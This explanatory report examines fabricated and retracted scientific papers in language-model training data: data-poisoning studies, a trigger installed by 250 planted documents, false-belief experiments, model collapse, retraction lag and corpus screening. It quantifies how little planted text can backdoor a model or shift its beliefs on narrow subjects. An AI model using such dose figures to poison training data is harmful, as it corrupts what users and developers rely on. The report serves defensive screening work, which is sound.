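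Correcting the fact afterwards may not repair everything that depends on it. In one set of runs with a small model, the researchers replaced true statements about capitals with false ones, then trained the model on the true capitals until it answered at least 96% of direct questions correctly. In the guessing game it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals. When the researchers had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. This case is closer to a real literature, where false papers rarely displace the genuine ones.

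### Why 250 documents can install a trigger

The most quoted number about data poisoning, 250 documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular string of characters. Models of every size learned to do this from 250 documents and otherwise wrote normally, but none learned it reliably from 100.

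The same 250 documents were enough for the attack to work on both the smallest models and the 13-billion-parameter ones, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Before this study, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

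The trigger string appeared only in the planted documents, so adding clean text couldn't dilute what the model learned about it. With aspirin, a model would also train on thousands of genuine papers, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 false ones could change its answers about the drug.

Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that a model can produce without learning any facts, whereas a false belief has to show up across many differently worded questions. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that earlier work had found more complex behaviours harder to install, and that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish models straight after their main training and didn't check whether the trigger would survive realistic instruction and safety training. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to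 German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

The two kinds of experiment used roughly similar amounts of planted text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion in all, so their lowest dose of 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens. The 250 documents made a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce gibberish, but Graf and colleagues' dose moved a much smaller model's preference between two companies by only 11 points, and by 2 points after instruction tuning. The models differed in more than the planted text, so this comparison can't show how much more text it takes to shift a belief than to plant a trigger.

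### Share of the subject and share of the corpus

Suppose someone plants two false papers in a training corpus of 10 million. They make up 0.00002% of the corpus, but their share of the text on their own subject depends on how much else has been written about it. If they describe an invented disease like bixonimania, that share is 100%. If they make a false claim about a drug with 1,000 genuine papers, it is 2 ÷ 1,002, or 0.2%, so their share is 500 times as large for the disease as for the drug. To reach 10% of the literature on the drug, someone would need 111 false papers, and to reach half, 1,000.

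Two of the belief experiments show what different shares might do. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with their two smallest models, the training text included 465 true statements about each capital as well as the false ones, so it is possible to calculate the false share:

| Experiment | False share of the new text on the subject | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 5–9% |
| Churina and colleagues | 50% | 27–33% |
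| Tian and Rizoiu, 500 false statements | 52% | 55% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 1,000 false statements | 68% | 100% |
| Churina and colleagues | 90–100% | Over 55% |

The two experiments measured false answers differently, so only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable. In each experiment, false answers increased with the false share. The drug's share of 0.2% is well below the lowest tested here, so two papers would probably have no detectable effect.

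The shares in the table exclude any text about these facts that the models were trained on before the experiment. Churina and colleagues' models had presumably been trained on many thousands of statements that Paris is the capital of France, and a few million words of new text still changed some of their answers. Text added late in training may therefore affect a model more than its share suggests, which matters to developers who keep updating a model on recent papers.

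The relevant subject is also usually narrower than the drug as a whole, and even a heavily studied drug can have many side effects that few papers discuss. If only 12 of the 1,000 genuine papers discuss whether the drug is safe for children, two false papers on that question make up 2 of the 14 papers about it, or 14%.

However, a model may not learn the claim even at a 100% share. Two papers of 7,000 tokens each would together contain about a thirtieth of the text in the 250 documents that installed a trigger, and 100 of those documents were too few to install it. The invented disease might need to spread to blogs, news sites and other papers before a model learned it. Those pages would also count towards the share, including any that called the disease a hoax.

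Larger models may need fewer mentions of a paper to learn it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy. Accuracy rose with the size of the model and with the number of scholarly works on the topic. Across 16 models of known size, these two factors explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. According to the fitted slopes, a tenfold increase in model size helped roughly as much as a 600-fold increase in the number of works. A large model could therefore learn a fabricated paper on an obscure topic that a small one would forget, although the study tested only recall of genuine works.

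Adding clean text doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers used 600 poisoned examples to train a 4-billion-parameter model to take on a persona. Adding clean examples of the same kind made the persona stronger, while adding general instruction data almost eliminated it. A persona is a style of behaviour rather than a factual claim, and the clean examples didn't contradict it the way a genuine paper contradicts a false one. Still, the result is a reason to test a model after adding clean text rather than assume that dilution has worked.

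### An accidental case

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to no real technique, but several language models learned it. In a 2025 article for *The Conversation*, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it to two-column papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

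The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reappeared decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because of a translation error. In Persian script, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Snoswell and colleagues gave models passages from the original papers to complete. The older models BERT and GPT-2 didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the phrase persisted in some later models.

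The case fits the idea that a false claim's influence depends on its share of what is written about the subject. The phrase was very rare, but almost nobody had contradicted it in writing, because scientists don't write papers to say that a technique doesn't exist. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source, though they couldn't confirm this for models whose developers keep their training data secret.

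An editor who finds the phrase in a manuscript has good reason to ask questions, but can't tell from the phrase alone whether it came from a chatbot, a paper mill's template, a copied sentence or an honest mistranslation. Like bixonimania, the phrase is now too famous to be a good test of newer models.

### Training on model-written text

As AI writes more of the literature, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training set for the next model, and repeated the process. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

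When language models learn from text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions an unpopular finding, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those texts, the finding is lost, and no later model can recover it. Neglected studies, like those that contradicted the β amyloid claim, would be among the first to be lost, even if no one had planted anything false.

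In practice, developers don't throw out all human writing whenever they train a new model. In the original experiment, keeping 10% of the real data in every round left only minor damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. When each new model learned only from the previous model's output, performance got steadily worse. When the researchers kept the real data and all the earlier output, performance stayed roughly stable in models of text, images and molecules.

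They also worked out a simple statistical case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, in which the difference can be calculated exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error after ten generations is ten times the original. If the data accumulate, it follows

error ÷ original error ≤ 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. Language models are far more complicated than straight lines, but the text experiments pointed the same way.

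Journals and archives keep their old papers, so AI-written papers are unlikely to cause total model collapse as long as developers go on using the older ones. A gradual loss of rare findings is more plausible, because models already favour some papers over others in their citations, and each new round of papers could repeat that preference. A developer could check for this by testing successive models on a fixed list of little-cited but sound results.

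Keeping old papers protects a model's general quality but doesn't correct false claims. If the archive contains two fabricated papers on an obscure disease, each new model will be trained on them unless somebody removes them.

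## Correcting the record and screening training data

To remove fabricated papers from an archive, someone first has to know which ones they are, and the clearest public sign is a retraction. A retraction begins as a notice on one journal's website. Word of it then has to reach Crossref, the citation indexes, researchers writing later papers, encyclopedia editors and the people who build training corpora. Some find out years late, and others never do.

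### How far a retraction travels

The journal causes the first delay. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, reports a median of about 2.7 years between publication and retraction for biomedical papers retracted after January 2024. An editor may settle a clear case of plagiarism within weeks, but cases with many authors or disputed facts can last for years, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report for the publishers' trade association STM. Publishers also disagree about what deserves a retraction. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) examined 46,087 retractions and found that practice differed on every measure. One of the ten, the Association for Computing Machinery, calls its threshold "extremely high", so a short list of retractions isn't evidence that a publisher's papers are sound.

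Databases record most retraction notices, but *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that they mark retractions inconsistently. OpenAlex now does well on older cases. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked up 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and OpenAlex had marked 392 of them. PubMed had not flagged 11% of the papers it shares with the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref now distributes. The Retraction Watch database lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed had flagged, three quarters of them with notices from 2024 or later. Editors should check both PubMed and Retraction Watch, especially for recent retractions.

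Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before the notice, but only 0.47 times as many two years after it. They still received about two citations each that year. Authors who cite retracted work rarely mention the retraction. An earlier study of PubMed Central found that they did so in only 5.4% of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction.

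In Gracia's sample, later authors cited 212 of the 397 retracted papers (53%) a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 citations. Some of these authors may have been criticising the paper they cited, and Gracia couldn't confirm enough of the citations to measure how many relied on the retracted work.

Shi and colleagues found that half of the Wikipedia citations that needed correcting still hadn't been fixed after 3.68 years, and that the affected English pages had over 250 million views by October 2024. Many readers of those pages won't have reached the sentence that cites the retracted paper.

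Retracted papers are also common in training data. Gracia searched for 38,422 of them in peS2o, the collection of scientific papers in the open corpus Dolma, and estimated that it held about 12,200. It held almost half of the health and biology papers in the search. Journals had retracted all of them before December 2022, but in 79% of cases nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The estimate depends on matching titles, and an AI model did the checking. Not all of these papers were fabricated. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, and duplicate publication, where the findings may still be true, for 10%.

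A model trained on retracted papers will seldom identify them as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and their prominence should have helped. Yet the best model identified only 18% of them as retracted, and the worst 12%. The models did much better on three other articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", getting their status right in eight of nine attempts. Adding that label to the title should therefore help an assistant that retrieves the journal's current page, but not one that finds an old copy.

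### Whether links to retracted papers predict more retractions

Editors could act sooner if they knew which papers were likely to be retracted next. The "Feet of Clay" detector lists papers that cite retracted work so that readers can reassess them. In November 2026, Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such citations predict retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023. Mohasel Arjomandi counted each paper's references to work retracted by the end of January 2024, then followed the papers until the end of October 2026.

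| Retracted works cited | Papers | Retracted later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,277,289 | 0.035% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 0.51% |
| 3–4 | 6,175 | 0.83% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 0.76% |

The rate stops rising in the last row because 70% of those papers are reviews, which cite a lot of work and are almost never retracted. Without reviews, the rate reaches 2.3%, though that is only 10 of 441 papers. Some of the overall pattern comes from journals that retract papers in batches, since papers in the same journal often cite one another. But even within the same journal and year, papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction.

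Citations of retracted work are still a poor screen for bad papers. Flagging every paper that cited at least one retracted work would have produced 218,561 flags, and journals later retracted 683 of those papers, or one in 320. It would have missed 3,640 of the 4,323 later retractions (84%). Journals retracted nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. More of the 1,000 may deserve retraction, since journals are slow to retract and never retract many bad papers, but a flag is only a reason to check a paper.

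A journal's past retraction rate can be a better guide than a paper's retracted references, depending on the timing. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the top 1,000 papers ranked by journal retraction rate included 68 that were later retracted, compared with 11 in the ranking by retracted references. With the January 2024 start, after the wave, the journal ranking found only one. An editor can use both signals, set reviews aside, and recalculate the rankings as new retractions come in.

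### How the current controls compare

| Control | Catches | Misses | Wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' shared screening | Known mill patterns, coordinated submissions | New templates, journals outside the scheme | Honest papers that resemble mill papers |
| arXiv's rule on reviews | Unrefereed surveys in computer science | AI-written research papers | Sound surveys and opinion papers |
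| arXiv's ban for unchecked AI text | Invented references, leftover chatbot remarks | Fakes that someone has tidied up | Authors whose real references a checker can't find |
| arXiv's submission cap | Bulk uploads by one person | Groups that share out submissions | Productive honest authors |
| Delisting a journal | Future papers in that journal | The journals that sellers use next | Honest authors in the same journal |
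| Excluding citations | Citations to or from retracted papers | Bought citations in papers nobody has retracted | Fair citations from a retracted paper |

Publishers share their screening through the STM Integrity Hub, which combines tools from several companies and can reveal coordinated submissions to different publishers. STM (2025) reported that the Hub screened 125,000 papers a month and intercepted about 1,000 for suspected paper-mill activity, or 0.8%. According to STM (2026), by June 2026 the Hub was screening 200,000 a month for more than 50 publishers and still intercepting about 1,000, or 0.5%. The rate appears to have fallen, but some of the June figures may be out of date because STM dates their data to September 2025.

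At the lowest estimate quoted earlier, 2% of submissions come from mills, so 200,000 submissions would include 4,000 mill papers, and the Hub would be intercepting at most a quarter of them. Publishers' own checks may stop others. STM doesn't give a false positive rate for the Hub, and its report on publishers' practices lists false positives as an area that still needs work. According to Chemistry World, the tools don't make the final decision, so a wrongly flagged author may get a fair hearing if the journal's staff have time to give one.

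### arXiv's rules in 2025 and 2026

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review" before submission. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type and had left them to moderators' discretion. arXiv may extend the requirement to other fields.

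The rule can reach only about one in seven AI-written papers, because it applies only to reviews. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* found that reviews were more likely than other papers to be AI-generated, but that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. The rule could also halve submissions in the Computers and Society category. Still, it may protect the canon better than one would expect from those figures, because other authors copy references from reviews.

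In May 2026 arXiv added a penalty for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model had written. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes. Offenders get a one-year ban, and afterwards their papers "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue" (quoted in Research Information). In July arXiv's scientific director described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

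That is a high bar, and it should protect most honest authors if a person checks each case. The number of cases makes that difficult. Integrity specialists in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. Before the ban, most nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The ban also gives careless authors a reason to check their references, but fraudsters can avoid it by citing only real papers.

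Since 1 October 2026, each arXiv submitter may submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. September's 40,363 submissions had led to almost 9,000 support tickets, and a small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time, according to Gault.

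The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting. Anyone posting fake preprints could likewise spread them across several accounts. Posting the 15 fake SSRN papers described earlier to arXiv would have taken eight months with one account, but only one month with eight. But since January 2026, every new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, which makes extra accounts harder to get.

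Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' spare time and counts even rejected papers. The cap seems to have had little effect in its first month. Times Higher Education reported 42,000 new papers for October, or about 1,355 a day, compared with 1,345 a day in September. However, one month is too short to judge, and the two totals may not count exactly the same thing.

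SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months starting in November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). This must have kept out some sound work.

### When an index drops a journal or its citations

An index can respond by removing a journal or by refusing to count certain citations. Removal does little against sellers who switch journals, as the broker described earlier did, and it also punishes researchers who had nothing to do with the fraud. In the least affected of that broker's five off-topic journals, 34% of the papers were outside the journal's subject. If an index dropped that journal, the researchers who wrote the other 66% would lose as much as those who wrote the off-topic papers.

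Excluding citations is more precise. Since 2025 Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor's numerator, while still counting the retracted papers in the denominator. A journal's impact factor therefore no longer rises when a retracted mill paper cites it. But journals have retracted only a minority of suspected mill papers, and citations from the rest still count. An index could exclude those too, but would have to rely on classifiers or network methods that are often wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to publish two counts, one with all citations and one without the suspect ones, and let authors challenge the second.

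### Preparing a training corpus

Developers can't wait for journals to finish cleaning up, because they train new models every few months. The following order avoids some mistakes that are hard to undo later:

1. Record where each document came from, its DOI or other identifier, which version it is and when software collected it. Without identifiers, a developer has to match retractions by title, as Gracia did.
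2. Compare the identifiers with the Retraction Watch and PubMed lists, and remove or label every copy of a retracted paper, including preprints and copies on other websites.
3. Give each remaining paper a suspicion score based on several signals, such as a text classifier, images shared with other papers and references to retracted work. The references have to come from a citation index, because corpora may leave them out. In a check of 3,001 papers in peS2o, only three had a reference list.
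4. Remove near-duplicates, so that one text posted in 20 places doesn't count as 20 texts.
5. Keep a dated snapshot of the result. When a journal retracts a paper later, the developer can then look up which models learned from it.
6. Test the trained model on known false claims, both with direct questions and with tasks that depend on the claim. Include true claims, so that a model can't pass by denying everything.

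To find near-duplicates, software can compare short runs of words:

overlap = runs of words found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

If two abstracts each contain 200 different five-word runs and share 150, the overlap is 150 ÷ 250, or 60%. A low threshold will catch mill papers that differ only in the name of a gene, but also legitimate papers from one laboratory that describe the same method. The retraction check should come before deduplication because the software usually keeps only one copy of each text. It might otherwise keep an old preprint and discard the journal version with "RETRACTED" in its title.

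For the last step, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that cite papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

If two of an answer's ten supporting citations are to retracted papers and the answer doesn't mention the retractions, the score is 0.8. Fabricated papers that nobody has retracted don't lower the score, so an answer with a perfect score may still cite them.

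Labelling is an alternative to removal, and it works well in prompts. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages in European law. Without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one 99–100% of the time. Nobody has measured whether the same labels would work in training data.

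There is evidence that developers of open corpora take some of these steps. Gracia searched fixed public versions of four datasets, and one of them, FineWeb, includes collection dates for its pages. FineWeb's and Dolma's developers also describe how they removed duplicates. But peS2o contains thousands of retracted papers, so its developers either didn't check for retractions or missed these. Developers of leading commercial models have disclosed too little to show whether they remove retracted papers or score suspect ones. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included results on TruthfulQA, but that test is about popular misconceptions and covers few claims from retracted research.

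### What a filter removes

Suppose a corpus has one million papers, of which 5% are fabricated. A filter with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity removes 50,000 × 90% = 45,000 fabricated papers and 950,000 × 5% = 47,500 sound ones. The table compares this filter with a more cautious one and with removing only retracted papers, assuming journals have retracted 14% of the fabricated ones.

| Method | Fabricated papers removed | Sound papers removed | Fabricated share of what is left |
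|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Retracted papers only | 7,000 | Almost none | 4.3% |
| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 35,000 | 9,500 | 1.6% |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 45,000 | 47,500 | 0.55% |

The strictest filter cuts the fabricated share to about a ninth, but more than half of what it removes is sound. Whether it is worth using depends on the subject. If a drug has 1,000 sound papers, the filter would remove about 50 of them, which would hardly affect a model. But if only six papers contradict a popular claim, as in the β amyloid literature, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.95^6) that the filter removes at least one.

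Checking all 92,500 removed papers by hand, at an hour each, would take 46 people a year. A developer could check only those on subjects with few papers, where each one matters most. The developer could also keep flagged papers but train on them a tenth as often. With the strictest filter, fabricated papers would then make up about 1% of the training text, and no sound paper would disappear completely. However, a model might not learn a rare finding that appears so seldom.

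### Who loses sound papers

A specificity of 95% is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on one group. Suppose 200,000 of the 950,000 sound papers come from countries whose papers the filter is more likely to flag, and it wrongly removes 15% of them. That accounts for 30,000 of the 47,500 mistakes. The remaining 17,500 fall on the other 750,000 papers, a rate of 2.3%. The overall specificity is still 95%, but the filter removes sound papers from the first group at more than six times the rate of the second.

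A filter could realistically exclude legitimate papers. The classifier for cancer papers flagged 36% of Chinese papers, and nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong. If a filter removes too much work from particular countries, a model will know less about the diseases, crops and laws studied mainly there. Screening can disadvantage other groups too. arXiv now requires an English version of every paper but accepts machine translations, which a detector of AI text may flag. Its endorsement rule is much harder to satisfy for someone working alone than for a student in a well-known research group.

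Developers could have experts check samples of removed papers from each country, language and subject, and adjust the filter wherever it removes too many sound ones. This would work better than keeping only papers from famous journals, since the cancer classifier flagged many papers there too.

### Changing incentives instead of policing papers

All these controls act after somebody already has a reason to fake a paper, and many researchers would rather remove that reason. If a promotion committee reads a candidate's three best papers and ignores totals, a fourth paper from a mill or 50 bought citations won't help the candidate. Fraudsters can get past a classifier by changing their templates, but they can't easily adapt to a loss of demand. Reform also spares honest authors the false accusations that every filter produces.

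STM accepts much of this argument and says that misconduct flourishes when institutions reward volume over quality and do little to check integrity in hiring. It points to two reform movements, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment and the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). DORA recommends that institutions not use journal metrics such as impact factors to judge individual researchers. As a publishers' association, STM has an interest in placing responsibility on universities. Many of its members charge authors for each paper they publish, so publishers' incentives need changing too.

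The usual reply is that such change is slow. DORA dates from 2012, yet among faculty who told Ibrahim and colleagues that they considered citations, most still relied mainly on Google Scholar. A university also has little reason to change first if its researchers will still be judged by the old criteria when they apply for jobs and grants elsewhere. At an hour per paper, reading three papers by each of 100 applicants would take 300 hours, though reading only for a shortlist of ten would take 30. Committees that stop counting citations may also rely on famous names and universities instead.

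Reform would also leave existing papers in archives and corpora. It wouldn't stop a company or government that wants a false claim accepted, because academic promotion isn't its motive. Screening will still be necessary, but a department can start reading its shortlisted candidates' papers without waiting for national reform.
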